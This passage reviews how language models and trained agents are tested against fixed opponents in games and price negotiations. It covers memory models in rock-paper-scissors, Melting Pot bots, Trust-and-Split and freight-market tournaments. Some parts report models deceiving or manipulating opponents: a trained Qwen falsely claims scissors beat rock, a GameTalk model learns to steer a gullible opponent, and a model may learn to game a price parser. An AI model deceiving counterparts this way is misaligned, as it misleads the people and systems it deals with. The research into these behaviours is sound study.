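A low score against a bot can mean that the model missed the pattern or found it but failed to act on it. Evaluators can separate the two by telling the model the bot's strategy. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, did this with Hypothetical Minds, an agent that uses a language model to propose and test theories about its opponent. When the agent wasn't told the strategies, it succeeded and failed against much the same bots as people did. When it was told, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots, so its main weakness was in coming up with the right theory.

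### Memory carried between games

The experiments so far measure learning within one long game. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from one game to the next. Its system, MemoPilot, adds a second language model that takes notes for the player. After each game, this memory model reads the record of play and its earlier notes, then writes new notes of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The player sees only the advice at the end of the notes. Cai and colleagues kept the player's weights fixed and trained the memory model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each set of notes according to the player's score in the next game.

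A game lasts six rounds, and the score is wins minus losses, so the maximum is 6. The opponents are copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, each with a written strategy in its prompt. One strategy is to open with scissors. After losing a round, the opponent should play the move that beats the player's last move; otherwise it should repeat its own. A player who knows this can win all six rounds with rock, scissors, paper, rock, scissors, paper.

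The researchers used 32 strategies for training and kept 32 others for evaluation. The held-out strategies rely more on conditional triggers, including rules that depend on whether the round number is odd or even. The table gives Qwen2.5-14B's average score per game over five consecutive games. Each figure is an average over 64 evaluation runs.

| What the player receives | Average score |
|---|---|
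| Nothing from earlier games | 0.43 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 |
| Notes by untrained Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 |
| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 |
| The opponent's written strategy | 0.75 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced players | 1.00 |
| Notes by the trained memory model | 3.28 |

The first row is the no-memory control. The player can still see the earlier rounds of the current game, so its average of 0.43 reflects whatever it learns within six rounds plus any habits that happen to work. For a player at chance level, the standard error of this average would be about 0.11 if the rounds were independent. The no-memory player is therefore probably slightly better than chance, while the player with the full record, at 0.02, is indistinguishable from chance.

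The second row shows that access to the evidence isn't enough. This player had all the information that the memory model used, but it did worse than it did with no information, perhaps because it didn't pick out the relevant moves from the rest. GPT OSS 120B's decline in the 300-round games looks similar, but the stronger models in that study could use much longer records.

The untrained notes use the same format as the trained ones and come from the same base model, so the rise from 0.21 to 3.28 is due to training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, reached half the trained score. The trained notes worked equally well when the larger Qwen3-235B was the player, with a score of 3.27.

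The 3.28 average also understates how much the system had learned by the end, because it includes the first of the five games, played before any notes existed. If that game scores 0.43, the other four must average about 4.0. When the system first played five games against the same opponent and the researchers scored only the next five, the average was 5.22, close to the maximum.

In another test, the system played five games against one opponent and then five against a different one, keeping its notes. It averaged 2.56 against the second opponent, compared with 3.28 for a system that started against that opponent with no notes. The old notes did some harm, though the system still recovered enough to finish far above the no-memory control. This suggests that most of what it had learned was specific to the first opponent. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker that Cai and colleagues also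 tested, practice against a different opponent instead raised the score from 2.03 to 3.26 chips. The poker notes may have contained advice that works against many opponents, so the gain over the no-memory control probably reflects both adaptation to the opponent and better general play.

The poker tests also included an opponent with its own memory, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Against this opponent, the system's score fell from 2.03 to 1.25 chips, although the system's ability to learn was the same. An evaluator who used only the learning opponent would have underestimated that ability.

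These results are strong evidence that the memory model can handle unfamiliar written strategies, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar opponents, because Qwen2.5-14B played the opponent in both training and evaluation. The memory model may have learned some of Qwen's habits, such as its typical mistakes with complicated rules. Running the held-out strategies on a different model, or as code, would test this.

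Cai and colleagues also calculated an Elo rating for every strategy from a round robin, and found that the training and held-out sets both covered a wide range of strength. This makes it less likely that the held-out opponents were just weak. But a rating measures how well a strategy does against the others in the pool, not how hard its pattern is to find. A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors may do reasonably well against opponents that don't adapt, even though it is easy to beat after a few rounds.

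### When a prompted opponent breaks its own rule

A computer program will follow a rule such as "copy the last move" without error, but a language model may misread the history or skip a condition. In one sample prompt from Cai and colleagues, the history is written from the other player's point of view, so "You" labels that player's moves and "Opponent" labels those of the model playing the opponent. If the model mixes up the labels, it will repeat its own last move instead of copying the other player's.

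Human annotators checked for such errors by reviewing each strategy for coherence, running short pilot games and comparing the moves with the written rule. They revised strategies that the model didn't follow and dropped those that remained unstable. This is sensible, but short games can easily miss occasional errors. An opponent that breaks its rule in 10% of moves will still play six moves without a mistake 53% of the time. It would be better to run several hundred rounds, check every move by computer and publish the share that followed the rule. Cai and colleagues don't report this share.

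The missing figure affects how to interpret one of their main findings. When the player received the opponent's written strategy, its score rose only from 0.43 to 0.75. They conclude that the player had trouble turning correct facts into good decisions. That may well be right for a small model. If so, the contrast with Cross and colleagues' agent, which did very well once it knew the rules, would come from the difference between the two players. However, Cross and colleagues used bots that followed their rules as designed. If some of the prompted opponents misread their instructions, the written strategy was partly wrong, while the trained notes described how the opponent really played. The score of 5.22 after ten games shows that the opponents were highly predictable, but it doesn't rule out misreading, because an opponent that misreads its rule the same way every time is also predictable.

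### Which measures carry over to dialogue

Evaluators need only a score to measure change across games and transfer to held-out opponents, so they can use both measures in a negotiation or any other conversation with a measurable result. They can also measure recovery by replacing the opponent's strategy partway through a series of dialogues and comparing the model's later results with those of a model that starts fresh against the new strategy. This comparison is important because the second strategy may be harder to deal with than the first.

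The other two measures depend on the best response, which is usually unknown in dialogue. It is known for some opponents, such as a scripted buyer with a fixed schedule of bids. With a prompted buyer, nobody can calculate the highest price that some argument might have obtained. Evaluators can instead use the best result that any tested policy has achieved against the same buyer. If one seller averages 70% of the gains and the tested model averages 55%, the model falls short of the best response by at least 15 points, and possibly by much more.

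Dialogue also provides fewer measurements. A 300-round game yields 300 scored moves, while a thirty-turn negotiation may yield one price. Dialogue has no equivalent of the random player's average score of zero, so the evaluator has to measure the starting level by experiment. This makes the no-memory control much more important than in rock-paper-scissors.

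## Opponents trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen

A rule such as "copy the last move" fully defines an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, but not in Clean Up, a video game in which seven players earn points by picking apples that grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. An opponent meant to clean whenever others do has to find the river, watch the other players, aim at the pollution and get back to the orchard, using only a small image of its surroundings. Writing this behaviour by hand would be slow, and most of the work would have to be redone for another game.

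Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained opponents by reinforcement learning and then froze them. They credit earlier research on Capture the Flag, Dota and StarCraft II with testing agents against held-out opponents, but Melting Pot turned the idea into a general method and a public benchmark, with 21 games and more than 80 test situations. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded it to over 50 games and 250 situations. The players move around a map and never talk, and Leibo and colleagues name communication as the largest area of research they left out.

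### How a test works

Melting Pot separates a game from its players. The substrate is the map, the objects and the rules. The focal population is the agents being tested, and the background population is the trained opponents, or bots. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population.

The tested agents can train on the substrate as much as their developers like, usually with one another, but they never play with the background bots before the test, so all the bots are held-out opponents. The agents' parameters stay fixed during the test, though their memory still lets them adapt within an episode. Their score is the average return (total reward) of the focal players, excluding the bots.

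In some scenarios, a few focal agents join a majority of bots and have to fit in with their unfamiliar habits. Others test whether a few unfamiliar bots can disrupt cooperation among a majority of focal agents. Leibo and colleagues also fill every place with copies of a single agent to see what happens when everyone behaves alike.

### Making a background bot

The designers choose the behaviour they want, then a reward that should produce it. In Capture the Flag, for example, the bots earned 1 point for hitting an opponent, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. The reward can use information that the tested agents never receive, such as exactly who hit whom.

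If no single reward produces the behaviour, the designers train a bot to pursue several simple goals, switching between them at random during training, and then write a short program that chooses the goal. They used this method to make the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others do. Leibo and colleagues call it a puppet. It is part scripted and part trained, because people wrote the strategy and the bot learned the skills to carry it out.

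The designers then choose the bot's training partners. They include some that are likely to resemble the agents it will face in the test, because a bot trained only with copies of itself may fail against other agents. Finally, they run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, including some that weren't in its training, and reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do. Candidates that pass stop learning and serve only as opponents.

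### One scenario in detail

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red tokens, which stand for defection. A player starts an encounter by hitting another with a beam, and the tokens the two have collected determine their payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each player 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. The player with the lower payoff then sits out 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, or if they tie, the player who was hit sits out.

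In one scenario, a single focal agent joins seven bots that cooperate until partners have defected against them twice and then try to defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect.

They tested three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, each in an ordinary version that maximises its own reward and a "prosocial" version that maximises the group's. They also used two reference players. One moves at random. The other, the exploiter, trains directly against the scenario's bots for up to a billion steps, which gives an estimate of the best response. The normalised score places each agent between the worst and best results:

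normalised score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

| Agent | Return with its training partners | Return among the seven bots | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 7.1 | 52.3 | 0.85 |
| OPRE | 7.1 | 46.8 | 0.75 |
| V-MPO | 7.3 | 33.3 | 0.51 |
| Prosocial A3C | 20.0 | 8.7 | 0.07 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 22.8 | 7.5 | 0.04 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 18.6 | 10.1 | 0.09 |
| Exploiter | – | 60.8 | 1 |
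| Random | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0 |

The prosocial agents did much better with their training partners but much worse with the bots. An evaluator who looked only at the training results would have ranked the agents in the wrong order for this scenario.

The high scores may not reflect the skill the scenario was designed to test. The ordinary agents' low returns with one another suggest that they mostly defect, which is not what the designers recommended. But a visitor can defect on each of the seven bots twice before they are all retaliating, which is worth up to 14 × 4 = 56 points, or less if the bots provoke one another first. In a companion scenario, the bots retaliate after one defection, which halves the maximum to 28. A3C's return fell from 52.3 to 32.9 there and the exploiter's from 60.8 to 36.8, while prosocial A3C's hardly changed. A3C may therefore have done well by exploiting the bots'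 delay in retaliating, without recognising that they reciprocate.

The rule about sitting out also favours defectors, because they stay in play after beating a cooperator. In version 2.0 both players leave the map briefly after every encounter, and Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma games. The payoffs, scenarios and training had changed too, so the new rule may not fully explain the result.

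In a third scenario, with seven bots that cooperate unconditionally, all six tested agents and the exploiter earned less than they did among the retaliating bots. Even the random player earned 1.9 points, compared with 5.0 among the retaliating bots. This result is harder to explain, because unconditional cooperators should be easier to exploit. The two sets of bots must differ in some way besides their stated strategies, perhaps in how often they start encounters.

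### What Melting Pot found

Agents often did well with familiar partners and badly with strangers. Stag Hunt, in which hunting the stag scores well only if the other player also hunts it, is an extreme example. With their training partners, prosocial OPRE averaged 41.6 and ordinary OPRE 29.5. Among seven bots that nearly always chose the safer hare, prosocial OPRE scored 2.4, barely more than the random player's 1.3, while ordinary OPRE scored 26.4.

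Selfish agents did better overall, but in Clean Up only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Prosocial V-MPO earned 188.6 with its training partners there, while ordinary V-MPO earned nothing because no agent kept the river clean.

The ranking of the algorithms changed between versions of the benchmark. V-MPO came first in 2021, followed by OPRE and A3C, but a modified A3C came first in version 2.0. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had added a component to A3C that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. The benchmark was therefore partly measuring implementation details, which fixing the opponents can't prevent.

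The normalised scores can also mislead. The exploiter is not always a good estimate of the best response. In one scenario of King of the Hill, a team game, it scored −991, about the same as the random player, while V-MPO scored 628. A3C scored −895, which is 0.06 after normalisation. Without V-MPO in the study, A3C would have had the highest return and a normalised score of 1 for the same play. In Coins, another game, the random player did so badly that every trained agent looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. Evaluators should publish the raw returns alongside the normalised ones and keep the two reference scores fixed when new agents are added.

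### What training adds and what it takes away

Training allows behaviour too complicated for a script. It also makes opponents easy to vary, since changing a reward or a training partner can produce a new opponent for an existing game. Leibo and colleagues even made partners for a form of cooperation that agents had not yet learned. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to guard separate entrances to a room of apples without overharvesting. The designers penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room, and the bots learned to guard one entrance and pick apples only on their own side.

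This bot behaves like a trustworthy partner, but it learned only to avoid a line. It might stay on its side even after its partner leaves the other entrance open. The evaluator can find such a failure only by experiment, and can easily miss an occasional one in 10 to 30 episodes.

The bot's behaviour also depends on its training partners, so its reward doesn't always explain how it acts. The aggressive bots in version 2.0's Territory games had no special reward for attacking, but became aggressive because they trained with bots that had one. The designers did this deliberately, but the same process can give a bot unintended habits.

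For simple strategies, a script is clearly better than a trained bot. Version 2.0 has trained bots that play tit-for-tat in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, but they are useful mainly because the players have to act on a map. If players only had to choose between cooperating and defecting, a few lines of code would do the same job. One of the more complex bots starts by defecting and switches to tit-for-tat only if the other player punishes it. This makes it a good test of adaptation, because an agent has to punish the bot to discover the switch and then cooperate to benefit from it.

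### Can a trained opponent talk?

The Melting Pot bots can't negotiate directly with a language model, because they take in images and output movements, and a bot trained for one substrate generally can't play another. An evaluator who wants a trained opponent that talks has to start with a language model.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used opponents trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each sends one free-form message, then both simultaneously request a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Both players see the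 hands and requests after each round, so they can catch a lie and punish it. The players communicate in natural language, but much less than in an ordinary negotiation.

If the players are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, one earns 100 and the other nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

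The researchers trained small language models by self-play. When each copy maximised its own reward, training led to greed: the models reported their hands honestly and then demanded all the coins. Models trained to maximise the sum of both rewards learned to cooperate, but greedy players could exploit them. The third method, Advantage Alignment, changes the credit that a player receives for its action in round t:

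credit = A_t + βγ · B_t · (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

Here A measures how much better the player did than in comparable games, B is the same measure for the other player, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives older rounds less weight. The term rewards actions that help the other player if the player has recently done well, and actions that hurt the other player if it has done badly. The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programmed that rule into the model.

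The table gives average points per round for models based on Qwen2.5-7B, over eight training runs.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
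| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Against the Advantage Alignment model, a cooperative player earns more than a greedy one, as it should against a reciprocator. The researchers also froze these models and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them, and the new models learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that cooperation is the best response, though the failed exploiters in Melting Pot show that a training run can miss an existing weakness.

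Piche and colleagues also tried prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. It played fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule is simple, but didn't achieve robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split. This failure is the study's strongest argument for training an opponent, even though prompting one takes far fewer resources.

The same technique can test a language model directly. The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained the much smaller Qwen model against it. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that Qwen therefore deserved the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 nano also began to do worse against Qwen after about 150 steps. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single training run.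 The experiment therefore shows that these models were exploitable in this setting, but it provides little evidence about stronger models or ones that reason for longer.

### Training for longer conversations

In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) train a language model against a fixed opponent in games where players exchange several messages before they act. In one method, they copy a conversation at a chosen turn, let the model reply differently in each copy, play all the copies to the end, and reinforce the replies that led to better results. They report improvements over untrained models in rock-paper-scissors, a pricing game and a bargaining game.

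The preliminary experiment is the most informative for choosing an opponent. The learner played rock-paper-scissors but was not allowed to play paper, so it had to gain its advantage by talking.

| Training reward | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Game result | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| Game result and predicting the opponent | 21% | 35% | 43% |
| Game result and influencing the opponent | 56% | 28% | 16% |
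| The same, plus natural language | 57% | 26% | 17% |

To reward influence, the researchers asked the fixed opponent how likely it was to play each move at that point in the conversation, then calculated the highest expected score against those probabilities. This partly solves the problem of finding a best response in dialogue, since it identifies the best final move after a given conversation but not what would have been best to say earlier. The stated probabilities are also approximate, because the opponent gives them without the private reasoning it does before a real move.

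The win rates depend heavily on how gullible the opponent is. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent that ignored the conversation and played rock two thirds of the time and paper one third would hold the learner to an average of −1/3, whatever the learner said. The untrained model averaged −0.32, and the model rewarded for influence averaged 0.40. Training therefore taught the model to steer this opponent, and it might do much worse against one that ignored the conversation. The final version was also worse at predicting its opponent than the untrained model. Such a model could be a useful opponent for testing resistance to persuasion, but a poor one for tests that need an opponent to respond sensibly to the other side's actions.

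### Freezing an opponent that talks

Piche and colleagues used their frozen models as opponents in their own study and released their code. In GameTalk, the learner practises with a fixed player, and the trained models are the ones tested. Neither study provides a reference pool, a published set of frozen opponents against which others can score their models.

Training code alone would not provide a fixed opponent, because a new training run can produce a different one. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5 in self-play, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the reported 41.6 is not close to either group's average. All three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. An evaluator would need to choose one successful run and publish its weights. This is practical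 for a model like Qwen2.5-7B, which has a permissive licence, and a run takes about 48 hours on one H100 processor. A company's closed model is unsuitable as the base, because the evaluator can't keep a copy.

Like any prompted opponent, the model would also need a fixed prompt and sampling settings. The release should specify the software that runs the model, the format of the game history and the format of the answers, since Piche and colleagues note that behaviour can change with the requested answer format.

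The frozen model would then need quality control like Melting Pot's for its bots, using unfamiliar language models as partners and conversations that go beyond its training. The checks should cover its language as well as its moves, because training for results can damage both. Some of Piche and colleagues' failed runs stopped following the required format, and the GameTalk model rewarded for influence often gave terse, unnatural replies until the researchers added a reward for natural language. A tested model might respond to these oddities instead of the opponent's strategy, and the score alone wouldn't show which.

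## Negotiation against opponents that follow a concession rule

Training a language model to bargain, freezing it and checking how it behaves takes a lot of work. If the players only have to agree on a price, an evaluator can instead use a formula to set the opponent's prices and a language model or templates to put them into words.

A player's reservation price is the worst price it will accept, and its target is the price it hopes to get. A concession schedule determines how far the player has moved from its target towards its reservation price at each point in the negotiation. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, use this schedule for the lowest bid a seller will accept:

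θ(τ) = RP + (Target − RP) × (1 − τ/T)^γ

RP is the reservation price, T is the number of turns the seller has, and τ is the current turn. Suppose the seller has a reservation price of 100, a target of 200 and six turns, and γ is 2. On turn 1 the term in brackets is 5/6, which is 0.694 when squared, so the seller accepts any bid of at least 169.4. The table shows the threshold for four values of γ.

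| Turn | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.3 | 183.3 | 169.4 | 148.2 |
| 2 | 181.6 | 166.7 | 144.4 | 119.8 |
| 3 | 170.7 | 150.0 | 125.0 | 106.3 |
| 4 | 157.7 | 133.3 | 111.1 | 101.2 |
| 5 | 140.8 | 116.7 | 102.8 | 100.1 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A higher γ makes the seller softer, because its threshold drops sooner. A buyer who keeps bidding 130 gets a deal on turn 3 if γ is 2, on turn 5 if γ is 1, and on turn 6 if γ is 0.5. The paper describes this backwards, stating that a γ above 1 makes the threshold fall slowly at first.

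The standard names cause similar confusion. Negotiation researchers call a player that holds firm until late "Boulware" and one that gives way early a "conceder". *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) uses a formula from 1998 in which a player has conceded a fraction t^(1/β) of the distance by time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. Halfway through, a player with β = 0.4 has conceded 18% and one with β = 3 has conceded 79%, so a low β means Boulware. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same exponent the opposite labels. An evaluator should therefore publish the threshold for every turn, as in the table.

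The seller also needs a rule for its offers. In the simplest program that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested, the seller opens slightly below its target, and each concession is half the previous one. The seller above would open at 185. If its first concession were 20, it would then ask for 165, 155, 150, 147.50 and 146.25. On turn 5 it would ask for 147.50 but accept 102.80, so a buyer who assumes the asking price is close to the seller's minimum will pay far more than necessary.

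The best response is to wait and pay 100 on turn 6, and a model that has learned to wait has nothing more to learn from this seller. The task is harder if the reservation price and γ vary between negotiations, or if the opponent's rule reacts to the other player. Nguyen and colleagues include a version of tit-for-tat that matches the other side's last concession dollar for dollar and occasionally concedes more to break a deadlock. Waiting works poorly against that opponent because it rarely concedes unless the other side does.

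### Making a rule talk

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis and colleagues, 2017), an early study of negotiation in free text, used a single neural network to choose offers and write sentences. Two players divided a few objects, and neither could see how much the other valued each one. The network first learned to imitate human dialogues and then improved through reinforcement learning. In the second stage it negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitation model, because when both players kept learning, their language drifted away from human English. Since the same network controlled offers and wording, researchers could not fix its strategy while letting its wording vary.

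CraigslistBargain, a 2018 collection of dialogues in which people haggled over goods from Craigslist advertisements, came with a system that separated the two jobs. Suppose a buyer writes, "The frame is scratched, would you take $120?" The system replies in three steps:

1. The parser, a set of handwritten rules, converts the message into a short code such as propose(price=120). The scratch doesn't appear in the code.
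2. The strategy module reads the codes so far and chooses the next one, such as a counteroffer of $150. Its developers can train this module or write it by hand.
3. The text generator finds a sentence from the human dialogues that suits the code and the context, then inserts the price. It might produce, "It's hardly been used, but I could do $150."

A fixed concession rule can replace the strategy module. Nguyen and colleagues say that separating strategy from the rest of the system raised the rate of agreement and avoided the degenerate behaviour that reinforcement learning produced when one network did everything.

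Language models can now replace the text generator, and evaluators can avoid the parser by making the tested model state its price in a separate field. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does both. Its opponent has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. In each round, a formula first determines whether the opponent accepts, walks away or makes a counteroffer. When it makes a counteroffer, it concedes a share of the gap between its last offer and its reservation price. A seller that last asked for 180, has a reservation price of 100 and concedes a quarter of the gap will ask for 160, plus or minus random noise.

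The program then draws a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (concede, hold or pressure), and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. The price is already set, so the message cannot change it, but it can contradict the offers that follow. If GPT-5.2 writes "this is my final offer" to convey pressure and the formula produces another concession in the next round, the opponent has made an unplanned bluff.

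Another approach is to prompt a language model to play the whole role, but this can produce a much softer opponent. Nguyen and colleagues compared scripted and prompted opponents in simulated negotiations between transport companies and a freight broker that always followed a concession rule. A scripted "hardliner" company reached agreement with the broker 4.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B, prompted to play a hardliner, did so 52.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that language models take less extreme positions than scripts.

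That is probably true, though the script was an unusually strict comparison. The script walked away in round 8 unless the broker had offered at least 60% of the way up the price range, and the broker's target started at only 50%. The prompted version also didn't match in every role. When it played a company that holds out until the deadline, agreement fell from 100% to 72%. The paper also gives the prompted opponents' sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is, as 0.7 in one place and 0.3 in another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse them.

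### What the price leaves out

Suppose the seller with γ = 2 is on turn 3, when it accepts any bid of 125 or more. The table shows what happens to four possible messages if a parser extracts only the price.

| Buyer's message | Price extracted | Seller's decision |
|---|---|---|
| I can pay 120. | 120 | Refuses |
| The screen is cracked, so 120 is fair. | 120 | Refuses |
| Take 120 or I'll buy one down the road for 115. | 120 | Refuses |
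| I'd go to 130 if you deliver it. | 130 | Accepts, without agreeing to deliver |

The first three messages get the same response. A human seller might accept 120 after the second message if the crack is real, or after the third if the threat is believable, since 120 is well above the seller's reservation price of 100. The fourth message creates a worse problem, because the two sides leave with different ideas of what they agreed to.

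A low score against this seller is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a model is. If the model stops giving reasons over a series of negotiations, it may have adapted correctly to an opponent that never responds to them. The final price also can't show whether lying helps, because true and false claims have the same effect.

The evaluator could add a rule for some arguments, such as lowering the seller's threshold by 10 if the buyer mentions a competing offer. But the parser then has to recognise every way of mentioning one, and its mistakes affect the tested model's score. The model may also learn how the parser works rather than how to negotiate, for example by discovering that the word "competitor" always earns a discount.

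This limitation can be an advantage in commercial use. The pricing program that Nguyen and colleagues designed doesn't process the other side's messages, so nobody can use them to talk it into a bad price or give it hidden instructions. Two of the three authors work for a freight brokerage, where this protection matters more than testing persuasion.

### A tournament between nine frozen negotiators

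The study by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, dated November 2026, is a large test of fixed negotiators in a simulated freight market. Shippers want a low price for moving their goods, and carriers want a high one. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, and each has six turns per negotiation. A matching procedure then decides which agreed deals go ahead. Shippers prefer the cheapest carrier and carriers prefer the shipper that pays most, so a player can agree to a deal and still end up without one.

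Each of the nine programs has a shipper version and a carrier version, and none of them learns during the tournament.

| Program | How it negotiates |
|---|---|
| R | Follows the threshold formula above, with shrinking concessions |
| RV | Like R, but compares accepting now with continuing |
| IS | Draws 24 guesses at the other side's limit and tests seven counteroffers against them |
| OPT | Searches for the offer with the highest expected value |
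| OPT2 | Like OPT, but fits a trend line to the other side's offers |
| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers |
| ML2 | Like ML, with a second learned model that decides when to accept |
| RL | Learned by reinforcement learning in one-to-one negotiations |
| RL2 | Learned by reinforcement learning against rivals for the same deal |

The balanced market had nine shippers and nine carriers. In the other two conditions, one side had only seven, and the researchers rotated which two programs they left out. The next table gives results for five of the carriers. The margin is the price minus the route's reference price, averaged over all negotiations, counting as zero any negotiation in which the carrier had no match.

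| Carrier | Matched, balanced | Matched, shippers scarce | Margin, balanced | Margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 79% | 62% | $98.50 | $65.10 |
| OPT2 | 80% | 69% | $83.50 | $64.40 |
| RL | 62% | 16% | $90.40 | $40.80 |
| RL2 | 92% | 92% | $28.70 | $36.40 |
| R | 93% | 94% | −$45.80 | −$62.10 |

RL's match rate fell from 62% to 16% when nine carriers competed for seven shippers. It had trained in one-to-one negotiations, where no rival could take a deal after both sides had agreed on it. RL2 trained with rivals and kept its match rate at 92%, but this doesn't prove that the training was responsible, because R also kept a high match rate without any training.

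RL's earnings held up better than its match rate, and it made about as much per negotiation as RL2. RL's margin averaged 3.2% of the reference price over all negotiations, or about 20% in those where it had a match. A carrier's offers can't exceed the reference price by more than 7.5%, so much of RL's income must have come from shippers that bid more than RL could have asked for. The shipper version of RL2 is the most likely source of those bids. In a round that the researchers traced, it opened near the top of its permitted range and the other side accepted at once.

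As a shipper, RL2 earned significantly less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute its poor prices to a mismatch between training and deployment. One of RL2's inputs describes how its other negotiations are going, but it had no others during training, so this input always had the same neutral value. In the tournament, RL2 negotiated with several players at once, but the researchers kept the input at the neutral value because RL2 had never learned to use any other. It therefore couldn't respond to how its other negotiations were going. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't yet tested it by retraining RL2 with a working input.

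Freezing a program preserves faults like this one. That keeps the test consistent across models, but a model could earn a high score by finding the fault, or just by accepting RL2's first offer.

### Language models in the same market

The researchers also tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model played 40 rounds as a shipper and 40 as a carrier. It shared its side of the market with R, OPT2 and ML2, and all four negotiated with the same four fixed programs. The researchers compared each model's earnings with those of its three rivals.

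The language models did significantly worse than OPT2 and ML2, which the researchers consider their two strongest programs, in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. Against R they had ten significant losses and four wins. Two of those wins are weak evidence of negotiating skill, because R lost about $61 per round as a carrier in these markets, so a model could beat it by making no deals and scoring zero. DeepSeek-R1 70B beat R this way. Its match rate was only 3% because it nearly always exceeded the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics card.

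Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, at $1,264 compared with $1,163 for R, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. All nine models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

The comparison also favoured the programs because they could see how their other negotiations were going, which OPT2 used to decide whether to hold out. The researchers say they gave each language model its price limits and the history of the current negotiation, but don't mention its other negotiations.

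The tournament contains almost no dialogue. Players mainly exchange prices by making, accepting or rejecting offers, so a language model had no chance to use arguments. Some models lost deals only because of formatting errors. DeepSeek-R1 7B forfeited one negotiation by trying three times to accept while also stating an amount, which the rules didn't allow.

All four authors work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and they disclose this as a potential competing interest. They have published their code and logs, so other researchers can check the results.

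### When is an opponent strong?

OPT2 and ML2 were among the best carriers in the balanced market, but RL's average margin was higher than OPT2's, and the differences between the three weren't significant. As shippers, OPT2 and ML2 came seventh and eighth out of nine, while R came second, though none of the differences between the top eight was significant. The results therefore don't clearly show that OPT2 and ML2 were the strongest programs in either role.

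The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has run every year since 2010, and many of its entries try to work out what the other side wants. In 2022 Dave de Jonge introduced MiCRO, a strategy that does not try to do this. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and opens with the best. Whenever the other side makes a new proposal, MiCRO offers the next deal on its list. If the other side only repeats an earlier proposal, MiCRO also repeats one of its own. It accepts any proposal that is at least as good for itself as the next one it would make.

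MiCRO did better than the strongest entrants from four years of the competition. According to a summary by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, this was possible because regularities in the competition's standard scenarios made modelling the opponent unnecessary. A model that beats a former champion in those scenarios might therefore just be making small, matched concessions. MiCRO is a good fixed opponent to include, because any entrant said to benefit from modelling its opponent should at least do better than MiCRO against the same players.

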